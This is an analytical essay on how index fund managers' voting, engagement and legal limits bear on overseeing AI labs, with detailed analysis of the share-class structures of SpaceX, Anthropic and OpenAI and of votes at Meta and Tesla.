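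Vanguard held 1,931 engagements in 2024, according to its *Investment Stewardship 2024 Annual Report*, and 20% fewer in 2025. The pause lasted less than three weeks, so it probably explains only part of the fall. The companies Vanguard met made up 66% of its assets in both years, which suggests that it mostly dropped meetings with smaller holdings. Vanguard would probably still have met a trillion-dollar lab, though it might have said less.

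The SEC relaxed its position slightly in September 2026, when it clarified that managers would not lose the right to use the short form because of routine engagement. In October it published a report on the 2021 campaign in which a hedge fund, Engine No. 1, replaced three ExxonMobil directors with support from an investor coalition called Climate Action 100+. *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026) reported that the SEC brought no charges against the Big Three but warned that belonging to a group that promotes rival directors could count against a manager's passive status. Managers who joined a coalition to replace a lab's directors would run the same risk.

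No single asset manager yet owns enough of a lab for this limit to apply. State Street and Vanguard each own roughly 0.2% of SpaceX, far below 5%. If the Big Three owned 25% of a lab's float, split equally, each would hold 5% of the company once the float reached about 60% of its shares. The restriction would therefore begin just as their votes started to matter. Managers are unlikely to speak more freely before then, since BlackRock states at every meeting that it is a passive investor, whatever the size of its stake.

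### The coal lawsuit and asking rivals to slow down

Antitrust law is a greater danger for a manager that wants several labs to hold back together. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their combined stakes in coal companies to reduce output, raising the price of coal and electricity. The managers denied it. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

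American antitrust law has an exemption for people who hold shares purely as an investment, but it doesn't protect those who use the shares to reduce competition. The states argued that the managers had lost the exemption by pressing for lower emissions.

The parallel with AI is close. If BlackRock asked Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet to delay their next models by six months, it would be asking competitors to supply less of their product at the same time. A court might accept that the purpose was safety, but few asset managers would want to take that legal risk.

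Managers have much more freedom if they speak to each lab separately and avoid the subject of output. BlackRock could ask Anthropic and SpaceX, in separate meetings, how they protect their model weights. It could publish a view that every lab should let outsiders test its models. It should not tell one lab about another's plans, or make its request to one depend on what the others agree to do. BlackRock already stays well within these limits, and did not join other investors in engaging with companies in any country in 2025.

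So the law permits roughly the cheap precautions that diversified investors have the clearest case for. It is most restrictive of a joint slowdown, which only an owner of all the labs would be well placed to request.

### Proxy advisers and shareholder proposals

Many investors buy voting recommendations from proxy advisers, the largest of which are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to review their rules on these firms and consider changing or repealing those rules. The order's title calls the advisers "foreign-owned and politically-motivated".

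The order doesn't restrict what a fund manager may say to a lab, and the Big Three don't much need the proxy advisers' opinions. When ISS recommended voting against management on shareholder proposals in 2025, BlackRock sided with management about 77% of the time. Smaller investors depend more on the recommendations. If the advisers became more timid, fewer shareholders would probably join a manager in opposing a lab's directors over safety.

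The SEC has also proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8, which determines when a company must put a shareholder's proposal on the ballot it sends to all shareholders. In *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and that state law and companies' own documents should determine this instead. It released the plan on September 16, 2026, with a comment period of 60 days after official publication.

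The proposed repeal is not yet final. *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reported that opponents could challenge a repeal in court, and that some investors fear a "race to bottom" between states. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026) reported that opponents were still preparing to lobby Congress on December 1. But the rule has already become less predictable. Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids* reported that SEC staff had permanently stopped answering companies that ask whether they may exclude a shareholder proposal.

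One could argue that little would be lost, because a proposal about catastrophic AI risk would probably have failed anyway. BlackRock backed or abstained on only 3 of 352 proposals on climate, nature and companies' effects on people in 2025, and Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it considered in the United States. Median support for such proposals at American companies was 8.9%, down from 15.8% in 2023.

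But shareholder proposals also prompt conversations. Vanguard had to study Apple's AI disclosures because a shareholder had put the subject on the ballot. BlackRock does not file proposals, nominate directors or run public campaigns, so it depends on others to raise a subject formally. Without proposals, a manager could still raise the same points with a lab in private, but it would have fewer occasions to do so. Its main way of showing displeasure would be to vote against a director, which is poorly suited to requesting a specific change such as a better safety test.

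### Permission to stop voting

The newest measure, the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, confirms that a manager and an index fund may agree that the manager will not vote at all, will always abstain, or will vote only on major events such as mergers and contested elections. The fund's board agrees to this on the fund's behalf, so a manager would not need to ask each saver.

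Almazora's *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (December 2, 2026) reported that the guidance also approves of passing votes back to investors and of mirror voting. In mirror voting, a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so it doesn't affect the result. At a company with a dominant founder, a mirror-voting fund would cast most of its votes with the founder.

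No manager has to do any of this, and the managers have reasons to keep voting. BlackRock calls voting a basic right of share ownership and voted at about 99% of its meetings in 2025. Companies also need the votes. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds stayed away, but the funds could avoid this by abstaining, because abstentions count toward a quorum.

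Still, managers could be tempted to give up their votes, because voting costs money, brings in hardly any fees and has exposed them to lawsuits and investigations. A manager without votes could speak to a lab about catastrophic risk with less legal worry, since it couldn't threaten to vote against anyone, but the lab would also have less reason to listen.

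## Voting control: what outside shareholders can decide

The fifth premise is that fund managers' votes can change a result. If they can't, it doesn't matter whether a fund manager votes, abstains or copies other shareholders. At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds about 82% of the votes. At Anthropic, the seven founders hold just over half, and a trust chooses most of the directors. OpenAI has not yet published what its public shareholders could decide.

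### How share classes separate money from votes

A company can issue several classes of shares that carry equal rights to profit but different numbers of votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founder owns 10 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 90, with one vote each. The founder has 100 votes and the public has 90, so she wins every majority vote while owning a tenth of the company.

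She could even sell a few of her shares and still win. If she owns a fraction *x* of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else has one-vote shares, she keeps her majority as long as

10*x* > 1 − *x*

which means that *x* must be more than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

Some companies go further and give the public no votes at all, or create one special share with a fixed percentage of the votes, however many other shares exist. In 2025, 41% of American IPOs were by companies with more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter in Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

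Shareholders elect the directors and must approve certain large changes, such as most mergers. But resolutions that shareholders propose are usually advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes. Investors who want a lab to be more careful than its leaders want it to be therefore need power over the directors.

### SpaceX: a majority for one person

SpaceX's public investors own Class A shares, with one vote each, while Class B shares have ten. Before the IPO, Musk owned 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Selling new shares to the public reduced his share of the votes only slightly. To Vima reported that he was expected to own 42.5% of the company's equity after the IPO, about half his share of the votes.

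Outside shareholders can't elect even a minority of SpaceX's board. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026), Class B holders alone elect a majority of the directors, and the two classes elect the rest together. Musk decides the Class B seats as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and the other seats as long as he holds most of the votes overall. Selling part of his stake would not necessarily weaken his control of the board, because the Class B seats depend on his share of Class B, not his share of the company.

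Musk is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. He can be removed from those jobs only if he votes for it, as investors pointed out in a letter described by Fortune (2026). Because SpaceX is a controlled company, Nasdaq does not require it to have a majority of independent directors, or independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay.

SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas law and the company's bylaws also restrict lawsuits. Shareholders must take most disputes with the company, its directors or Musk to private arbitration instead of court (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They give up jury trials and class actions, in which many investors sue together. The SEC long prohibited companies from requiring shareholders to arbitrate claims, but changed its position in September 2025.

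A shareholder can also sue directors on the company's behalf (a derivative suit), but at SpaceX this requires a stake of at least 3%. That is about 390 million shares, worth about $58 billion at mid-November's price. This is 20 times State Street's holding and about 70% of the float. Texas law also protects directors from liability unless they committed fraud or deliberate misconduct, knowingly broke the law or exceeded the company's powers. Directors who carelessly approved the launch of a dangerous AI model would probably not be liable.

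SpaceX has also adopted Texas's optional limits on shareholder proposals. To put a proposal on the ballot, a shareholder must have owned at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. Under the current federal rule, $25,000 of shares held for a year is enough. State Street could easily meet the $1 million requirement, but many of the small investors and campaigners who file proposals could not.

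Texas also requires the proposer to ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. Shareholders other than Musk hold only 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet that requirement without asking him.

Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters that this combination of limits "closes the voting door, the courthouse door and the proposal door". Even if one of these limits were lifted, an investor who wanted to change xAI would still have to persuade Musk.

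### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Two have a claim on its profits, and the other three exist only to give certain people votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
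| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, sets out this structure. General votes are on matters put to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the directors that the trust doesn't choose. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns Class A holders that they generally won't affect the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg reports.

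*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%. Neither can vote its Class N shares on general matters. If either sells shares to an unrelated buyer, they become voting Class A shares, but Class A's total share of the vote stays at 49.9%. The sale therefore dilutes the votes of other Class A holders but not those of the founders.

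Anthropic has also put Class N shares worth about 5% of the company into its own Public Benefit Fund. Together with Amazon's and Google's Class N shares, these make up at least a third of the company, which leaves at most two thirds as Class A. An index fund manager with 1% of Anthropic would therefore have about 0.75% of the general votes, compared with at most about 0.3% for a 1% stake in SpaceX.

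### How the founders vote their share

The Class F share belongs to a company whose members are the seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The share disappears only if the number of founders who are still members stays below three for 90 days.

The founders vote the share as a group. If most of them can't agree how to vote it, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so outside shareholders could decide the result. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favor a resolution and 40% oppose it, the founders' 50.1% splits the same way and the resolution passes with 60% overall.

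Outside shareholders will probably not decide votes often, because seven founders voting yes or no can't tie unless someone abstains. A tie becomes more likely once a founder leaves, because six people can split three to three. The founders can also keep the decision from outside shareholders by settling their differences before the vote. The rule gives outside shareholders influence when the founders are split, but not when they disagree with founders who are united.

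### How many directors the trust chooses

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The other three are elected in the general vote, and the founders can decide all three with their Class F share. Older accounts differ because the company has since changed its board. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a board of five, on which the trust would start with one seat and eventually have three.

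The trust's majority is slightly less secure than it looks because one of its four seats needs an additional approval, as Zinner notes. If the trust couldn't fill that seat, it and the founders would each have chosen three directors. One of the trust's seats was already vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke any tie on the board.

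The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can only choose and remove directors, who oversee the executives. The trustees also choose their own successors, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

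Employees may also have a say in the trust's future. *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) reported a plan to let employees break ties on some issues. The Class E shares in the prospectus give them votes on what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) called specified protections. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that is right, the founders would need the support of employees, who also own shares.

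If enough of Anthropic's founders leave, the Class F share lapses and Class A holders gain control of the general vote. They could then elect three directors and pass resolutions that management opposes. But the trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still choose the other four directors, a majority that outside shareholders could not replace.

### Public benefit status

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. The purpose stated in its prospectus is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

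This legally protects directors who delay a profitable product because it might harm outsiders. It doesn't specify how much profit they should give up, and two boards could weigh the same interests and reach opposite decisions. Anthropic has written that the legal form was not enough because it permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it. The company created the trust partly to provide that accountability.

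Diversified investors might welcome such a duty. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company are free to ignore harm to shareholders' other investments, but Anthropic's directors must consider the people who would lose money in an AI disaster, including most savers. However, fund managers cannot vote out directors who give those losses too little weight.

### OpenAI: a foundation in control

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation. When the company restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would appoint all the business's directors and could replace them at any time. The foundation then owned about 26% of the business, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest. Later sales of new shares have probably reduced both percentages.

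If OpenAI listed on those terms, outside shareholders would have no say over who sits on the board, but they might still vote on other matters. With one vote per share and the 2025 stakes, the foundation and Microsoft would together have about 53% of the votes, so a resolution they both opposed could get at most 47%. With Microsoft's support, it could get up to 74%. On these other matters, OpenAI could be more open to investor pressure than SpaceX or Anthropic.

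That is still a forecast, because OpenAI could change its share classes before it lists. A prospectus would have to state whether the public gets any votes, whether Microsoft's shares carry votes, whether executives get a special class, and who could end the foundation's right to appoint directors. These terms may differ from the 2025 arrangement, since companies can change their voting structure for a listing, as Anthropic did when it introduced its founders' share only for the IPO.

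### The highest vote that outsiders could win

If the controlling shareholders oppose a resolution, it can win at most the votes that everyone else holds. That is 18% of the votes at SpaceX and 49.9% at Anthropic, where that is the total for all Class A shares.

At Anthropic, the ceiling on votes outside the founders' control is lower, because the founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or nearly 1.7 billion together. If Anthropic has 18 billion shares and no more than two thirds of them are Class A, the founders own at least about 14% of the class. At most about 43% of all votes are then outside their control.

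These ceilings also assume that every outsider votes, which never happens at a large company. The last column shows support as a percentage of the votes cast if outsiders cast 70% of their votes, all for the resolution.

| Company | Votes opposed | Ceiling if all outsiders vote | Ceiling if 70% of outside votes are cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 82% | 18% | 13% |
| Anthropic, counting only the Class F share | 50.1% | 49.9% | 41% |
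| Anthropic, counting the founders' Class A shares too | About 57% | About 43% | About 34% |

A headline result can therefore be misleading. If a resolution on AI safety got 12% at SpaceX, newspapers might report a crushing defeat, but at least two thirds of the votes from shareholders other than Musk would have been in favour (12% divided by 18%). Removing the controlling shareholders' votes before working out the percentage gives a better measure of what outside investors think.

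Much of the 43% at Anthropic belongs to employees and early investors, who may side with the founders, so a contested vote would not necessarily be close even though 43% is near a majority. IPO buyers have only about 4% of the general votes, although their share will rise as early investors sell.

### What outsiders can still do

Outside shareholders can still embarrass a company. If most of them voted against a director after a serious AI accident, the director would keep the seat, but journalists, regulators and the lab's own staff would notice. The founders would have to explain why they disagreed with most other shareholders. Such pressure seems more likely to work at Anthropic, which presents itself as a responsible company.

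Outside shareholders also keep a few legal rights. American corporate law generally gives a class of shareholders a separate vote on changes that would take away its rights. That protects the limited power Class A holders have, but it doesn't help them get a better safety test. At Anthropic, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit with the public interest.

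Investors could get more influence from a lab's need for money than from their votes. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares, but it has commitments of roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Zinner. If it later needs to sell more shares, large buyers could ask for better safety disclosure before they invest. Index funds can't bargain this way, because they have to follow the index whether or not the lab agrees.

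Anthropic's suppliers have more to bargain with than its public shareholders do. Google and AMD have agreed to provide financing if Anthropic meets certain conditions, and other suppliers have contracts that set out what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that this doesn't prove they have used those rights to pressure the company. If they did, their influence might not favor caution, because a supplier that sells chips and computing capacity would usually gain if the lab bought more.

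### The case that insulation protects safety

Founder control would be a good thing if founders were more careful than their shareholders, because founders who can't lose a vote can refuse investors who want them to move faster. An investor who wants a high share price next year may object to a safety test that delays a product, and a chief executive without voting control may give in. Diversified investors might also prefer speed if they expected AI to raise the value of the rest of their portfolios.

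Anthropic has warned investors that it may not put short-term results first. On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced a decision consistent with that warning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, and alignment means making the model behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

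Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Management made these decisions, and shareholders had not requested them in any resolution. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay shows that Anthropic was willing to slow down a little on its own.

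The delay is weaker evidence that insulation from shareholders affected Anthropic's decision. Boards of ordinary companies can also postpone a product for six weeks, and shareholders could hardly have organized a campaign against the delay before it ended. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A year-long delay that let a competitor take a large part of Anthropic's business would be a better test. Investors in an ordinary company might respond to such a delay by trying to replace the board, which Anthropic's investors couldn't do.

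The share price doesn't suggest that investors would have tried to stop the shorter delay. On December 3, the shares closed 46% above the IPO price. But index funds were buying that week, and investors may have thought that six weeks would cost the company little.

Ritter's figures make it harder to argue that founders with special votes usually waste their investors' money. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class fell behind by 2.4 points. But popular companies may find it easier to get investors to accept weak voting rights, so founder control may not explain the higher returns. High returns also don't show that a company was careful with other people's safety.

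Founders who are protected from shareholders still face pressure from competitors. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic tells investors that it must use AI to speed up its own research or lose to its rivals. If the founders believe that, they may go faster even though nobody can vote them out.

### The case that nobody can correct a mistake

Voting control that protects careful founders from impatient investors also allows reckless founders to ignore worried ones. If Musk decided to release a dangerous model, even shareholders who understood the danger could do almost nothing about it. The argument for insulating founders from shareholders therefore depends on who is in control. It is hard to defend as a general rule for AI labs, because nobody can know when a company lists whether its founder will still have good judgment ten years later.

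Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel warned in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that when the person who controls a company owns little of it, other shareholders bear nearly all the loss from a bad decision, while the controller may keep a private benefit such as status, power or a job. If a decision wasted $10 billion of a company's value, a controller who owned 42.5% would lose $4.25 billion, while one who owned 1.3% would lose $130 million.

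Dario Amodei's stake is close to the smaller figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that it was about 2%, and 240 million of 18 billion shares would be 1.3%. The seven founders together own about 9%, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The objection therefore seems to apply much more strongly to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

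For AI risk, though, a small stake can have the opposite effect. Take again the lab worth *L* that could gain *G* from an early release with a probability *p* of disaster. Someone who owns a fraction *e* of the lab, and cares only about its shares, accepts the risk if *p* is below *G* / *L*, whatever the size of *e*. Now suppose she would also get a private benefit *P* from being first, and that a disaster would cost her *V* beyond the value of her shares, because she cares about the people it would hurt. She accepts the risk only if

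*p* < (*eG* + *P*) / (*eL* + *V*)

With *L* = $1.5 trillion and *G* = $150 billion, as before, the limit is 10% if *P* and *V* are both zero. The table shows the limit when either of them matters to her.

| What else the controller cares about | Highest risk with a 1.3% stake | Highest risk with a 42.5% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 10% |
| Being first, worth $1 billion to her | 15% | 10.2% |
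| Avoiding harm to others, worth $20 billion to her | 5% | 9.7% |

Bebchuk and Kastiel are right that a small stake weakens the financial discipline on a controlling founder. The founder's other motives, such as ambition or conscience, then count for more. Financial discipline pushes a lab toward profit, which doesn't always make it safer. At Anthropic, the effect of weaker discipline on safety depends on whether the founders care more about avoiding a disaster than about winning. Outside shareholders have to guess, and they can't vote the founders out if they guess wrong.

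The founders also have reason to care about the share price. At $121 a share, each founder's 240 million shares are worth about $29 billion, so a 10% fall would cost each of them about $2.9 billion on paper.

### Whether the trust can do the correcting

Unlike SpaceX, Anthropic has a trust outside management that could in principle stop a founder who was making a terrible mistake, by electing directors who would dismiss the chief executive. If the trustees used that power well, savers would get some of the protection they hoped for from stewardship, even if their fund managers did nothing.

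However, no shareholder can replace the trustees if they are careless or wrong. Fortune (2026) described a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about "mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. Only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have ever had them. The arrangement failed badly at Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI had a crisis in 2023. Three cases are too few to show that the idea can't work, but guardians have not yet successfully overruled a powerful company's leaders in any of them.

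On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do so, and OpenAI's investors had no vote. But employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. People still dispute whether the dismissal was justified.

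OpenAI's investors brought back a chief executive whom the board didn't trust. They did this without votes, because the company needed their money and its staff. If Anthropic's trustees tried to remove a founder over safety, they would need employees and investors to accept the decision, or at least not organize against it. Fund managers could help by publicly supporting the trustees, even though their votes could not decide the outcome.

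## Deference: how index funds vote when founders are in control

The sixth premise is that fund managers will vote against founders. In recent years the Big Three have rarely opposed the leaders of large American companies. That alone doesn't prove deference, because a manager that always put its clients first would also support competent leaders most of the time.

### What counts as deference

Suppose a founder asks shareholders to approve a large award of new shares. A fund manager defers to the founder if it votes for the award despite expecting it to cost its clients money. If it votes for the award expecting its clients to gain, it agrees with the founder. A manager that votes against the award has not deferred, even if the founder's own votes are enough to pass it.

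Outsiders cannot tell agreement from deference by a yes vote alone. Two clues to deference are a vote that conflicts with the fund manager's own stated policy and a vote that differs from those of other investors who hold the same shares.

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers have strong incentives to defer to executives. Companies choose who manages their employees' pension plans, and a fund manager known for opposing executives might lose some of that business. Fund managers also fear a political backlash. The Big Three's combined votes make them an obvious target for politicians, and they attract less attention when they side with management.

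These motives don't have to be strong, because a manager earns so little from voting well. For example, a manager might charge a 0.05% fee and hold 5% of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, and a vote might be able to raise the lab's value by 1%. If the manager has a one in 100 chance of changing the result, opposing the founder earns it an expected $3,750 a year in extra fees. Losing a single pension account of $7.5 million would cancel that out.

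The pension motive may be weaker at AI labs, which have few employees relative to their value. But executives at other companies might notice if a fund manager opposed a famous founder.

### Why a yes vote is often right

Most votes are routine. *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (Stewart, 2026), a study by the research firm Morningstar, finds that director elections make up about 78% of the proposals that managements of large American companies put to shareholders. All shareholders together backed 95.6% of management's proposals in the year to June 2025, so the Big Three's average of 98.7% is high but not extraordinary.

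An index fund also can't sell its shares if a good chief executive leaves. Suppose a pay award to the founder would cost the other shareholders 8% of the company's value, and the shares would fall by 40% if the founder left. Voting for the award is right if refusing it would raise the chance of the founder leaving by more than 20 percentage points (8% divided by 40%). Careful analysts could easily disagree about whether refusing it would raise the chance that much.

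The Big Three stand out more on proposals from other shareholders. The table shows how often each manager's funds voted for these proposals at large American companies in the year to June 2025.

| Manager | Management's proposals | Shareholders' governance proposals | Environmental and social proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlackRock | 98.8% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| State Street | 97.2% | 17.6% | 5.4% |
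| Vanguard | 99.6% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Average of 50 American managers | 95.6% | 37.6% | 16.0% |

The Big Three were much less likely to support such proposals than a typical manager voting on the same companies. This gap is not a direct measure of deference, because the average counts small managers as much as large ones, and smaller firms may have more clients who want this support.

BlackRock's support for management is much lower when its votes outside the United States are included. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports that its index team sided with management on about 88% of proposals worldwide in the year to June 2026. Bebchuk and Hirst's theory would predict more deference in the United States, where American companies' pension business is at stake. But the difference could also have an innocent explanation, because BlackRock's most common objection to directors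 is that a board lacks independence, and it raises this most often in Asia, where controlling shareholders are common.

### Reading a vote at a controlled company

A simple formula removes a founder's votes from a result and leaves the other shareholders' opinion. Let *s* be the fraction of votes cast for a proposal, and *f* the fraction of votes cast that belong to insiders. If the insiders all vote against it, support among everyone else is

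*s* / (1 − *f*)

If the insiders all vote in favor, as they usually do for the company's own candidates for director, outside support is

(*s* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

It is easy to use the wrong value of *f*, because a founder's share of the votes cast can be larger than their share of all votes. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, holds 60.8% of all its votes, according to its proxy statement, Meta (2026). He had about 69% of the votes cast at the annual meeting in May 2026, because many other shareholders didn't vote.

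Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that the most popular AI proposal at that meeting won only 10.2% of the vote. The proposal asked Meta to report on the risks of using data unethically or improperly to build AI. UAO Research (2026) reported that the strongest AI governance proposal won about 27%, but the proposal that won 27.1% asked for an annual vote on executive pay. Dividing 27% by the 39% of votes that Zuckerberg doesn't hold would therefore wrongly suggest that an AI proposal had 69% support among outside shareholders.

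The newsletter *Meta AGM Results* recalculated the results without Zuckerberg's shares.

| Item | Official result | Without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Equal voting rights | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publishing results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on AI data | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Re-election of director John Elkann | 82.7% | 44.6% |

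These figures leave out abstentions and assume that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended. Meta's other directors and executives hold about 0.1% of the votes, so including them would hardly change the results.

Zuckerberg's votes defeated the first three proposals. But both AI proposals would have failed even without his votes, because most outside votes were against them. AI proposals have also won little support at companies without a controlling founder. One on AI bias won 2.4% of the vote at IBM in April 2026, and support for those at Apple and Amazon in 2025 was no higher than the low teens in percentage terms, according to UAO Research.

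That isn't necessarily deference, because an investor could fear an AI disaster and still see little value in a report on data collection. But it means founders' special votes are not the only obstacle to AI proposals.

### How BlackRock and Vanguard probably voted at Meta

At least one of the largest fund managers, BlackRock and Vanguard, very probably supported equal voting rights at Meta in 2026. Apart from Zuckerberg's, only about 229 million votes opposed the proposal. In filings from February 2024, BlackRock reported that it could vote about 143 million Meta shares, and Vanguard reported managing about 186 million, which together carry 329 million votes. Unless their holdings had shrunk a lot, they can't both have voted against it.

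The same reasoning applies to the annual vote on pay, which only about 197 million outside votes opposed. It does not show how either manager voted on the proposal for a report on AI data, because the more than one billion outside votes against that proposal could have included both managers' votes.

Support for equal voting rights would fit BlackRock's general approach. BlackRock reports that the shareholder proposals it backs most often concern governance, particularly the rights of minority shareholders. But a proposal for equal voting rights at Meta can't pass while Zuckerberg opposes it, so a fund manager can follow its policy and vote in favor without changing anything at the company. Such a vote is weak evidence of what the manager would do if its vote could decide the result.

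Outside shareholders also used the director elections to complain. The four directors on the committee responsible for pay, nominations and governance received the lowest outside support of the 12 candidates. One of them, Elkann, had missed more than a quarter of his meetings, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund publicly objected to him. All 12 directors kept their seats. Elkann would have kept his even without Zuckerberg's votes, because he ran unopposed and shareholders could only support him or withhold their votes.

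BlackRock normally wants a majority of directors to be independent, but accepts one third at companies with a controlling shareholder. At SpaceX, it could therefore support a board on which most directors had close ties to Elon Musk.

BlackRock has opposed a controlling shareholder when the rules gave minority investors a chance of winning. In April 2026, it backed two candidates nominated by minority shareholders of Klabin, a Brazilian paper company. Brazilian rules let minority shareholders concentrate their votes on one candidate and fill some seats without the controlling shareholder's vote. Both candidates won, which raised the number of independent directors from two to four out of 14. SpaceX's public shareholders have no comparable way to elect a director.

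### Elon Musk's pay at Tesla

Tesla is a better test than Meta because Musk has never held a majority of its votes, so large fund managers could affect the result. It also involves the same founder as SpaceX.

In 2018, shareholders approved a pay plan that could give Musk an enormous number of new shares. Vanguard opposed it. Later that year, *BlackRock Vote Piles Onto Elon Musk's Mounting Troubles* (Morris, 2018) reported that BlackRock had supported a proposal to replace Musk as chairman with an independent director. The proposal lost heavily.

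After a Delaware court struck down the pay plan in 2024, Tesla asked shareholders to approve it again, and this time Vanguard voted for it. Vanguard called the pay "a substantial outlier" but noted that Tesla's return from 2018 to 2023 was in the top 2% of American companies, according to InvestmentNews' *Vanguard switched from anti stance to help push Musk’s pay package*. State Street was the only one of Tesla's five largest institutional shareholders to vote against the plan, according to Blockchain.News' *Tesla Shareholder Voting Trends Impact 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), which relied on a social media post.

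BlackRock therefore voted for the pay but opposed the re-election of one director, James Murdoch. BlackRock's *Vote Bulletin* (2024) cites concerns about the board's independence, decision-making and ability to oversee management. These are serious concerns about a board that was recommending an exceptionally large award to its chief executive.

Vanguard's change of mind is understandable, since nobody knew in 2018 whether Musk would meet the targets, and by 2024 he had met them. Refusing to pay might also have led him to leave or to spend more time on his other companies. But Tesla's shareholders already had the gains, and a second vote couldn't affect the work Musk had already done. The benefit to clients of approving the pay depended on what he would do next, which Tesla's past return could not establish.

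In 2024, Vanguard also supported moving Tesla's legal home from Delaware to Texas, because it saw no material difference in shareholders' rights. The following year, Texas passed the law that lets companies restrict shareholder proposals, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Investors Reject Proposals to Trim Use of Texas Laws*. SpaceX now uses that law. Vanguard could not have known this when it voted, but a founder who chooses where a company is incorporated also chooses which state's lawmakers can later change its shareholders' rights.

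In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders voted on a new award worth up to $1 trillion. None of the Big Three said beforehand how it would vote, according to *Musk Wins $1 Trillion Pay Package* (2025). BlackRock never announces its votes in advance, because it doesn't want to influence other investors. The award passed with 77% support, according to PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*, but that total doesn't show how each of the Big Three voted.

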